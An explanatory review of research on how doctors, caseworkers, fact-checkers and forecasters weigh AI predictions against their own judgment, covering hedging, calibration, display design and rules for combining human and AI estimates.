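The accuracy figure may already include the failures. If an AI is always right on 80% of cases and guesses on the other 20%, getting half of those right, it will be right 90% of the time in a test. A doctor who hears "90%" and lowers it to allow for the guesses counts those failures twice. The same applies to calibrated probabilities. A further discount makes sense only if failures are more likely now than in the test.

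An AI's failures can also be systematic. Suppose that 20% of the time the AI loses its input and never flags anyone. A flag then keeps its full likelihood ratio of 9, because the AI can't produce one when it fails this way. The absence of a flag deserves only 54% of its usual weight. A doctor who suspects this kind of failure should discount only the absence of a flag.

The model also keeps q fixed, although people can learn whether an AI works. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 65% chance that the AI is permanently broken and right only half the time. If nine of its first ten predictions turn out to be correct, the doctor should lower that chance to about 4%. Persistent doubt makes more sense when it concerns particular kinds of patient, or when doctors rarely find out who had the disease. *Learning about Informativeness* (2024) studies a harder version of the problem, in which people see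 what others chose before them and must work out whether the source of everyone's information is any good.

Finally, an unusual patient may also make the doctor's own reading less reliable, and then that reading deserves a discount too. Overlap between the two readings can also lower the correct weight on the AI, even if no one doubts the AI's reliability.

### Do people override the AI when it is wrong?

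If people are hedging, they should discount the AI more in unusual cases, discount it less as they learn how reliable it is, and override it more often when it is wrong. The last of these is the easiest to check because software sometimes fails in real use.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline workers a tool that scored the risk to children from 1 to 20. The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. When the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it showed a warning, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had made the tool treat some facts about families as zeros.

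In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the workers responded. In a longer version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, usually by a small amount. About two thirds of the warnings that should have appeared did not.

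The workers relied on more than the displayed scores. Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, because once workers had investigated, the odds that the county offered the family services or reopened an earlier case were also higher when the displayed score was too low, by a factor of about 2.8. When a report should have had a warning, workers investigated about equally often whether or not the warning appeared.

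The 41 mistaken warnings may have misled workers, who seemed to investigate reports with these warnings more often than similar reports. Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services, but 41 cases are too few to be sure of either pattern.

The glitch didn't affect reports at random, so families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even their recalculated scores indicated. Workers could have learned about that risk from the caller. They could also see the correct records in the county's database, and many had made these decisions before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore have good evidence that workers used other information, but not that they gave the score the right weight.

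Even someone who ignores an AI will disagree with it at a higher rate when it is wrong, so that pattern alone doesn't show good judgment about when to trust the AI. How often the person is right when they disagree is more informative. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the doctor ignores the AI, they will disagree with it in 80 of the 100 cases where it is wrong and 180 of the 900 where it is right. The doctor will be right in only 80 of those 260 disagreements, or 31%.

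Goldsmith-Pinkham provides some evidence on whether radiologists are right to override an AI when diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. This suggests that many overrides were mistakes. But some clots may have dissolved after treatment, and the patients who had another scan may not have been typical.

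Fogliato and colleagues describe research on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when the mistaken recommendation was too low for a violent offense, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. If judges were only guarding against errors, and had no reason to expect them in one direction, they would have been equally cautious about both, so their own preferences probably played a part.

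### Unusual cases and known reliability

There is less evidence on whether people discount AI more in unusual cases. For an AI that reads only X-rays, an unusual case might be a patient whose clinical history greatly changes what the image means. A radiologist who discounts the AI in unusual cases should rely more on the history for such patients. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports nearly the opposite. Without AI, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this relationship reversed when they also saw the AI's predictions.

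Agarwal and colleagues found no significant interaction between clinical history and AI predictions in their average results, so this effect may be visible only when researchers separate the cases by how much the history matters. But if the effect is real, the radiologists weren't compensating well for the information the AI lacked.

AuntMinnie's article reports mixed evidence about whether people recognize a language model's errors. People with more expertise accepted fewer of the model's incorrect suggestions. Better explanations from the model made people more likely to accept its suggestions, whether correct or incorrect.

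Under the hedging model, if an AI is right 90% of the time when it works and 50% when it doesn't, and the chance of failure is 20%, people should treat it like an AI that is right 82% of the time. *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Liang, 2025) tested this principle in a laboratory. People reacted less to a source of uncertain accuracy than to one whose accuracy was known to be in the middle of the possible range, especially when the news was good. They therefore discounted for uncertainty more than hedging justifies.

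If hedging is the main cause of underweighting, telling people how accurate an AI is should often reduce underweighting. In the experiment on judging ages from photographs, accuracy figures made little difference. The fact-checkers knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and gave them a weight of 0.8, but there was no comparison group without this information. People can also reasonably give an AI less weight after learning how accurate it is, if they had expected it to be better. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research suggesting that people's preference for algorithms declines as they learn more about how well the algorithms perform.

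The physicians updated 41% less when a signal came from an AI instead of a dipstick test. They could have been hedging if they thought the AI was more likely to fail, but they would have needed a reason to think so, because the researchers had given both signals the same accuracy.

### Preparing for the worst case

So far, the hedger has been able to estimate the chance of failure, but a doctor using a new AI might have no idea whether that chance is 1% or 50%. Many people dislike options with unknown probabilities, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a well-known rule for such situations, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision-maker lists all the probabilities that seem plausible, works out each option's average outcome under each of them, and chooses the option whose worst average is best.

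The patient's chance of disease was 20% before the AI's flag. If the AI could be either working as intended or producing pure noise, the chance after the flag could be anywhere from 20% to 69%. The worst case is therefore an 80% chance of needless treatment if the doctor treats, and a 69% chance of missing the disease if the doctor doesn't. If the two errors are equally bad, the rule of choosing the option with the less bad worst case recommends no treatment, just as if the AI hadn't flagged the patient. A doctor who put the chance of noise at 20% would estimate a 53% chance of disease and treat.

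But worst-case reasoning can also give an AI too much influence. If missing a disease is twice as bad as treating needlessly, the worst case without treatment is worse than the worst case with it, so the rule recommends treating even if the AI is almost certainly broken. A doctor who thought there was an 80% chance that the AI's prediction was noise would put the probability of disease at 26%, below the treatment threshold of 33%, and wouldn't treat.

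Worst-case reasoning therefore justifies discounting an AI only when ignoring it is safer. Ignoring it may be safer when a new AI recommends irreversible surgery and the patient can safely wait, but it isn't when the AI warns of sepsis and waiting could be fatal. *Certified Decisions* (2025) notes that someone who cares only about the worst case will always choose the safe action if there is enough ambiguity. It then analyzes a compromise in which people minimize a weighted average of expected loss and worst-case loss.

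But ambiguity aversion may not be why people discount sources of uncertain accuracy. In the thesis that preceded the 2025 paper, Liang (2020) found no correlation between how people reacted to such sources and how they valued bets with uncertain odds.

### Protecting one patient or a whole hospital

A hospital has a reason for caution that doesn't apply to a single patient. Suppose radiologists misread 12% of X-rays. An AI misreads 8% when it works, but it has a 5% chance of having a hidden fault that would make it misread half of them. The AI's expected error rate is 10.1%, so a patient who wants the best chance of a correct reading should choose the AI.

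Over 10,000 X-rays, the radiologists will make about 1,200 errors. The AI will probably make 800, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will make 5,000. A hospital might reasonably choose the radiologists to avoid that risk, even though they make more errors on average. The concern grows as more hospitals adopt the same products. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, and about three quarters of them were for radiology.

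This doesn't mean each doctor should discount each prediction. That would make decisions worse whenever the AI works, and a faulty AI would still push every doctor's estimates in the same direction. Checking the AI regularly can have much smaller drawbacks. If the hospital compares 20 of its readings a week with a reliable standard, it will find one or two errors on average when the AI works and about ten when it has the fault. The hospital could then switch the AI off before the fault does most of its damage. Faults that affect only a small group of patients are harder to find this way, but the hospital could limit their damage by using more than one kind of AI or having radiologists read some of the X-rays without AI.

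The hotline workers protected many families from the glitch by overriding the tool, but the county may not have learned from those overrides that something was wrong with it. The tool displayed only a score, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the problem if they had seen the facts used to calculate the score. They also point out that workers might have trusted those facts and stopped checking the original records.

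### Liability and reputation

Doctors may also depart from a prediction they believe. If a doctor and an AI agree that a patient has a 3% chance of cancer, the doctor may still order a scan because a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit. Like the Kentucky judges' fear of blame, the fear of a lawsuit changes the level of risk at which the doctor acts without changing the doctor's estimate of the risk. Liability can also make doctors follow an AI warning they don't believe, if they worry about having to explain in court why they ignored it.

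Fear of liability probably doesn't explain why the radiologists gave the AI little weight. They knew they were reading old cases, so their answers couldn't harm the patients, and they reported probabilities separately from their recommendations. Habits from ordinary work could still have affected them, but a fear of lawsuits wouldn't explain why they lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

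Concern for reputation can produce behavior that looks even more like hedging. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a workplace where highly skilled workers override an algorithm more often because they have better information. Less skilled workers therefore override it to appear skilled, even when they know it is more accurate than they are. They do this more when the algorithm is uncertain, because skilled workers then disagree with it more often and an override looks more impressive. A hospital that saw more overrides of uncertain predictions couldn't tell from this alone whether its doctors were being careful or trying to look skilled. It could find out more by asking them privately for probabilities and rewarding accuracy.

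### What hedging cannot explain

Doubt about an AI is a reason to adjust an estimate less in response to its predictions, but not to adjust it in the wrong direction, as the radiologists tended to do when the AI was uncertain. Doubt can't explain this unless the radiologists also misunderstood what the predictions meant or how much the predictions overlapped with their own readings.

Hedging also can't explain the fact-checkers' main mistake, which was overconfidence in their own evidence, because distrusting an AI is no reason to put more trust in a weak search result.

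The radiologists didn't seem to have the extreme doubt needed to justify a weight of 0.26. Few of them thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in clinical practice. Of the 104 who wrote additional comments about it, 57 said it was helpful and two seemed confused by it, according to a language model that classified the comments. It would be odd to call a tool helpful while expecting it to produce noise 65% of the time, though people can find a tool helpful and still have doubts about a particular patient.

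The radiologists may also have reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave open. Someone who wrongly believed that the AI was unreliable, and that its errors were unrelated to their own, could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still underweight the AI and ignore the overlap in errors. Researchers could test this by asking radiologists beforehand how often they expect the AI to be right and how often they expect it to share their mistakes. If those beliefs implied the weights the radiologists later used, the problem would be their beliefs about the AI, not their reasoning.

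## Whether experience, training or presentation corrects the weights

People who underweight an AI because they don't know how good it is might stop doing so after using it for a few years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and two coauthors studied 117,063 scans from eight hospital sites that adopted an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an alert with an image of the suspicious area. As mentioned earlier, the share of these findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%. It reached that level by the second year and then stayed roughly the same. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 2 to 3% of the scans that the AI had marked negative, and this share hardly changed.

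### Why more agreement can mean worse decisions

Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, and 85 of those patients have a clot. A radiologist who rejects 30 of the flags, including all 15 false alarms, makes 15 errors. If the radiologist later rejects only 12 flags, all of them false alarms, the errors fall to 3. If the radiologist instead stops looking closely and rejects 12 flags at random, the rejection rate is the same 12%, but the errors rise to about 23.

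Radiologists may have learned from what happened to their patients, or they may have become too deferential. Hospitals may also have encouraged them to follow the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his coauthors don't claim to know which explanation is right. Many of the radiologists had little to learn from. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly seven a year for that radiologist.

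Follow-up scans give some evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan 31% of the time and both found none 65% of the time. Some of the rejections were therefore probably mistakes, although a clot could also have formed between the scans. The percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and the researchers combined all the years, so we can't tell whether rejections became more accurate. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot was about 10% both before and after the AI was introduced, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged.

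Experience with an AI could also make people worse at working without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, describes an observational study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In the procedures they did without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. If it did, those doctors should give the AI more weight than before, because they have become worse at finding adenomas themselves. Even if they gave it the right weight, their patients would lose the benefit of a good second opinion.

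### Who gains from AI help

Yu and colleagues tested whether a hospital could identify in advance the radiologists who would use AI well, and found that knowing their years of experience, whether they specialized in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before did not help. The study covered 136 radiologists from the original X-ray experiment. The half who benefited most from the AI improved by 0.47 percentage points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. But when the researchers used the three characteristics to predict who would benefit, the half with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09.

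Knowing how good one's own judgment is may matter more. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. They randomly assigned 493 of the participants to see an AI's probability for half the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and seeing its predictions raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. But 68% of the people with AI help did worse than they would have by always following it.

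The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy on photographs they judged without AI help. Someone who was 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time had a gap of 10 points. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from the AI. People who had low accuracy and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

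The log-odds formula shows how overconfidence can keep a participant from switching answers even when they give the AI its full weight. Suppose half the people in the photographs are over 21, and a participant is 80% sure that someone is. When this participant says 80%, they are right only 60% of the time. The AI independently gives a 30% chance that the person is over 21. The participant multiplies their odds of 4 by the AI's odds of 0.43 and gets 63%, so they still answer "over." If they knew that their evidence was worth only 60%, they would multiply 1.5 by 0.43, get 39% and correctly switch to "under."

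Underconfidence causes the opposite error, leading people to give AI predictions too much weight. In the experiment, less confident people lost more than confident people when the AI was wrong and less when it was right. Overconfidence was much more common, affecting about 80% of those working alone.

In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs, people who reported 10 points more confidence in their own first answers gave the AI about 0.03 less weight, and people who believed the AI was 10 points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more.

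Martin, who worked on the first photograph study, repeated its analysis with all 227 radiologists. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more from the AI. That difference is almost as large as the average gain of 0.52, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration separately at different levels of confidence, used only readings with a clinical history, or used only the subsample that most closely matches the 140 radiologists in the study by Yu and colleagues.

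Neither study assigned calibration at random. People who know their own limits may also be more careful, for example, so making someone better calibrated might not produce the same gain. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI reduced the gap in accuracy between the top and bottom quarters of participants by 34%, and that perfect calibration would have raised this to 61%. The 61% figure assumes calibration itself causes the difference.

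### Teaching people how accurate they are

The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence, and they were still overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites other experiments in which feedback on outcomes also failed to improve calibration. People can learn from a single result whether they were right, but not whether they should have said 90% or 70%. To find that out, they would have to record their answers and check how often they were right when they said 90%.

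Trainers can give people feedback on their calibration. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared people who received such feedback with people who didn't, while both groups worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, better-calibrated people relied on the AI more selectively and did better with it. However, the feedback usually requires many judgments from each person, often 100 or more. Researchers also disagree about how much training can achieve. Caplin and colleagues cite programs that improved calibration in under an hour. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, conclude from research on a wider range of biases that training rarely works unless it is extensive, and that any benefits tend not to carry over to other subjects.

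*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested an easier method, letting people watch an AI express uncertainty. In the experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practiced with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgments, and then took a test without AI or feedback. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much less certain than its accuracy justified. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

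Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. When people in this group said 90% at the start, the true chance was roughly two in three. By the final test it was about 77%, so they had become less overconfident. All three groups became 3 to 4 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

This is a problem for display designers, because the probabilities that taught people best made the AI look less reliable than it was. A doctor who took them at face value would give an excellent AI too little influence. A hospital could use cautious probabilities in training and calibrated ones at work, but the experiment didn't test whether the people it trained would later use an AI better.

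### Overcoming distrust

Evidence that an AI is accurate may help people who underweight it because they doubt its accuracy, but it isn't a reliable remedy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that they had seen perform better or that researchers had described as more accurate. But when Kovach and colleagues gave half their participants accuracy figures, the figures made little difference.

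Another approach is to replace the AI's probability with a simple recommendation. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. The specialists decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

| What specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
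|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The best display beat the exact probability by 4 points, or by 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster with the best display.

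Hiding the exact number helped because "above 50%" covers both weak and strong predictions. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. A specialist who sees that number may reject the loan over a small doubt. One who sees only "above 50%" knows that the chance could be anywhere between 50% and 100%, and is more likely to approve. The specialist will still approve most applicants at 95%, so hiding the number does little harm in those cases.

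This works whether people underweight the AI because they distrust it or because they are overconfident, but only if they should follow it more. In this experiment, the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, and always following it would have been right 82% of the time. Even the best display closed only about a third of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with exact probabilities and the AI's accuracy alone. A specialist with evidence of their own would need to know whether the AI was 55% or 95% confident to judge whether that evidence should change the decision. That may be why a three-level signal did no better than exact probabilities for the fact-checkers, who could search the web.

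A designer could also keep showing probabilities but exaggerate them. If the base rate is 50% and people give the AI half its proper weight, showing 94% instead of 80% will make them respond as they should to 80%. To offset the radiologists' estimated weight of 0.26, the display would have to show 99.5%. Anyone who gave the AI its full weight would then be almost certain that a patient was ill, when the patient had a one in five chance of being healthy.

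The exaggeration also stops working when people notice it. In the calculation by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, it raised the fact-checkers' accuracy only while they believed the numbers. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) suggests that people can notice. In one experiment, 126 participants identified cities from photographs with an AI. They received feedback and were told about the AI's calibration, and they could detect both overconfident and underconfident versions. Dreyfuss and Hoong warn that manipulation can erode trust, and people who feel deceived might then discount honest predictions too.

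### Recording one's own judgment first

People who copy an AI too readily need a remedy that makes them think for themselves, such as having to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that adding friction of this general kind reduced overreliance, although users liked it less. In the news experiment described earlier, an AI's verdict also had less influence on people who had already formed an impression.

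Asking people to record their own judgment first could make underweighting worse, since they may defend an answer they have written down. To check for this, Dreyfuss and Hoong did not ask specialists for an estimate until they had seen the second piece of information in a random 10% of cases. They separately varied whether specialists saw the AI prediction or the application first. Neither change systematically affected decisions. A hospital with confident, skeptical radiologists therefore has little reason to expect that asking for their judgment first will improve the weight they give AI predictions, though their recorded answers would help measure that weight.

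Explanations might help people notice when the AI is wrong, but the radiology trade press reported that better explanations can also make people accept wrong suggestions. The pulmonary embolism tool marked the suspicious area on the scan, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and his coauthors recorded how often radiologists hovered over that image. Radiologists who hovered over it for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the AI's findings, compared with 81% for those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts. Those who rarely looked may have been ignoring the tool, and those who looked often may have been finding its errors, but the data don't show which group was more accurate.

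### Telling people what the AI has seen

The store manager in the earlier example could use the sales algorithm better if they knew it had no data on street festivals. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested this idea in two further experiments on demand forecasting. Telling people which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced their prediction error by 25%. Getting them to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for information it lacked, instead of averaging it with their own, reduced the error by 34%.

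*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related method, which is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. In an ordinary week with no such information, the manager who would have forecast 140 units against the algorithm's 100 can answer "zero." The paper proves that this method gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast when human judgments contain random error. The manager no longer adds an error-prone reading of sales figures that the algorithm has already used.

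These methods prevent double counting when people can separate what they know from what the AI knows. A radiologist can separate out a clinical history that the AI hasn't seen, but not an X-ray that both have read. Hints greatly reduced correlation neglect in the container experiments, but nobody appears to have tested a remedy among professionals who share most of their evidence with an AI. The loan experiment came closest to doing so, but specialists who showed more correlation neglect on a separate test gained no more from the simple recommendations than others did.

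*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a theoretical solution from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. They argue that ordinary calibration isn't enough when people have information of their own, and that the AI's probability should also be correct within each group of cases in which the person is equally confident. In the earlier example, the radiologist says 60% when the AI says 30%. If 45% of such patients have the condition, the display would show 45%.

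But that 45% already includes the radiologist's own reading. If the base rate is 15% and the radiologist treats the 45% as independent evidence, their final estimate will be 87%. To benefit from the corrected figure, the radiologist has to adopt it without adding their own reading again.

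## Fixed rules for combining human and AI estimates

A hospital can record a radiologist's estimate before showing them the AI's, then use a formula to combine the two into a final figure. The radiologist still contributes evidence but doesn't have to judge how much weight to give the AI's. In the radiology experiment, a simple formula of this kind ranked patients better than the AI alone. For the fact-checkers, a joint classifier was about as accurate as the best split of cases.

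### From airline passengers to managers

According to *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), Laplace worked out how to combine two estimates of the same quantity in 1818, but decided that the method was infeasible without knowing the distribution of the errors. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in 2010), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, basing each set's weight on its past errors. The combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

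Meanwhile, psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas that add up facts about a case. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected several of these comparisons. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. "Equal weights" means putting all the facts on a common scale and adding them up. "Regression" means estimating the best weights from some cases and testing them on others.

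| What people had to predict | People | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat people in all three tasks and beat the regression in two of them. The regression won in the task where it had plenty of data, with 861 patients and 11 test scores. It lost on first-year grades, where it had only 90 students and ten facts about each. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per fact before trusting estimated weights over equal ones. Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights hardly affect the predictions. If X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

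Dawes still thought people were useful for identifying what matters in a case, but not for combining it into a prediction. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated overall severity. The ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on those features did.

In these comparisons, the formula was based on the same facts the people had. Managers often know things that aren't in a sales model's data, so their forecasts may be worth including in the formula. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) tested this in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, using five business forecasting situations. A combination of model and manager beat either one alone in every situation. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement.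 They also assessed the simple rule in the paper's subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager."

### The forecast combination puzzle

Plain averages kept doing well even though Bates and Granger had already given a formula for the best weights. Clemen reports that in a forecasting competition with 1,001 economic series, the plain average beat the other combination method that the organizers tried. His review lists more than 200 works, and in many of the studies the average was the best method or nearly the best. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports their finding that the best weighting schemes were often those that let the data adjust the weights little or not at all.

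Some methods of estimating weights did beat the plain average, including two of the five that Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried in *The Combination of Forecasts*.

The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations and a reanalysis of earlier results by Stock and Watson. The algebra for two estimates is short. Let D be the variance of the difference between them, sH² + sA² − 2r sH sA. If w* is the best weight on the AI and V* is the error variance at that weight, any other fixed weight w gives an error variance of

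V* + D(w − w*)².

In the earlier bone age example, the radiologist's typical error was 10 months, the AI's was 8 and the correlation was 0.5. D is then 84, w* is 0.71 and V* is 57.1, which gives a typical error of 7.6 months. Equal weights add 84 × 0.21², or 3.9, to V*, which raises the typical error to 7.8 months, still slightly below the AI's 8.

Suppose the hospital estimates the weight from past cases and gets it right on average. Claeskens and colleagues show that the error variance becomes V* plus D times the variance of the estimated weight, if the weight is independent of the new estimates. The estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and one half, which is 0.21 in this example. If the weight is not independent of the new estimates, the combination can also be biased, even when neither estimate is.

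*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that, under the most favorable conditions, estimating the weights for m forecasts from T past cases raises the expected squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T compared with the best possible weights, or 1/T for two forecasts. Equal weights raise it by 6.8% in the bone age example, so estimated weights should do better after about 15 cases. If the AI's typical error were 9 instead of 8, that would take about 67 cases, but the choice would hardly matter because both methods would have a typical error of about 8.2.

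Economists often have many forecasters and few past cases. Elliott and Liao used forecasts of US economic growth from a survey that began in 1968. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters, each group with more than 40 periods that all three had forecast. On new data, the plain average beat weights estimated from past forecasts in about half the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate and tended to make the same errors, so even perfect weights could have improved little on the average. Elliott and Liao show that when forecasters are this similar, averaging all of them loses the most accuracy when it would be best to drop some and average the rest.

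The economy also changes, so weights that suited one decade may not suit the next. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists such changes as another explanation for the puzzle. Kang found in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* that estimated weights were so unstable, both in simulations and for four well-known economic forecasters, that the combination often did no better than a plain average.

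Smith and Wallis support a compromise of estimating how accurate each forecast is but ignoring the correlation between their errors. In the bone age example, this gives the AI a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.71. The typical error is then 7.62, only slightly above the best possible 7.56.

The puzzle is less of a problem for a hospital that has thousands of past cases and only two estimates to combine. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) had that much data in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, although all their forecasts came from models. They forecast 94 measurements and treatments for intensive care patients, using five databases with between 4,490 and 77,115 stays. Weights learned separately for each variable reduced squared error by an average of 8.7% compared with the best single model. Averaging the five best models for each variable, with equal weights, reduced it by 7.0%, so most of the gain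 came from choosing which models to include. Learned weights did better than simple averaging only when they were constrained, for example by ruling out negative weights.

A hospital that wants a separate weight for each radiologist may still have too little data about each person, and a new employee has no record at all. It could start everyone at the department's average weight and move toward a personal weight as cases accumulate. Fracarolli and Riezler did something similar for variables with few observations.

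### When averaging is worse than the AI alone

Equal weights work well for forecasters of similar accuracy, but an AI may be much more accurate than the person. If the radiologist's typical error is 10, the AI's is 3 and the errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 5.2. The hospital would do much better with the AI alone. The best weighted average would give the radiologist a weight of only 8% and have a typical error of 2.9.

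We can find the exact point at which averaging stops helping. The error variance of a plain average is (sH² + sA² + 2r sH sA)/4, and averaging beats the AI alone if this is less than sA². If k is the human's typical error divided by the AI's, the condition becomes k² + 2rk − 3 < 0, or

k < −r + √(r² + 3).

| Correlation of errors (r) | Averaging beats the AI alone if the human's error is less than |
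|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the AI's |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times the AI's |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times the AI's |

In the main example, the ratio is 1.25 and the limit is 1.30, so averaging is only just worthwhile. If the AI's typical error fell from 8 to below 7.7 and the correlation stayed the same, the hospital would do better to drop the radiologist's estimate than to give it half the weight.

We would expect equal weights to fail when a model predicts much better than people do, as happened in one forecasting tournament. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the answer. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human evaluators,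 who included 346 managers and three trained investors. It was 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No combination of people and models that the researchers tried did better than the best model alone. With only 30 projects, all these figures are uncertain, and the best model's 0.74 probably includes some luck.

Including people can still be worthwhile when they are less accurate than the AI, if they make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others know. For example, suppose we average our AI with a second AI that also has a typical error of 8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The typical error of the average is 7.8, the same as when we average our AI with the less accurate radiologist.

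However, the second AI may be much cheaper. A single model can also give different answers to the same question, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging ten of its forecasts was much more accurate than using one chosen at random. Suppose half of our AI's error variance comes from this random variation. Averaging ten runs would reduce its typical error from 8 to 5.9, and then averaging in the radiologist's estimate at equal weight would raise it to 7.3. An organization should therefore compare a human–AI average with the best it can get from AI alone, including by averaging several runs or models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to divide five forecasts among five models was to take two from one model, one each from three others and none from the fifth.

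### Asking a second person to settle disagreements

Averaging needs numbers, but many decisions are a choice between two options. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule for these decisions called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. This is a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when their vote could change the result.

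The researchers compared this rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. They used ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. To simulate the rule, they combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI.

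The rule was more accurate than AI advice in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. It came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed:

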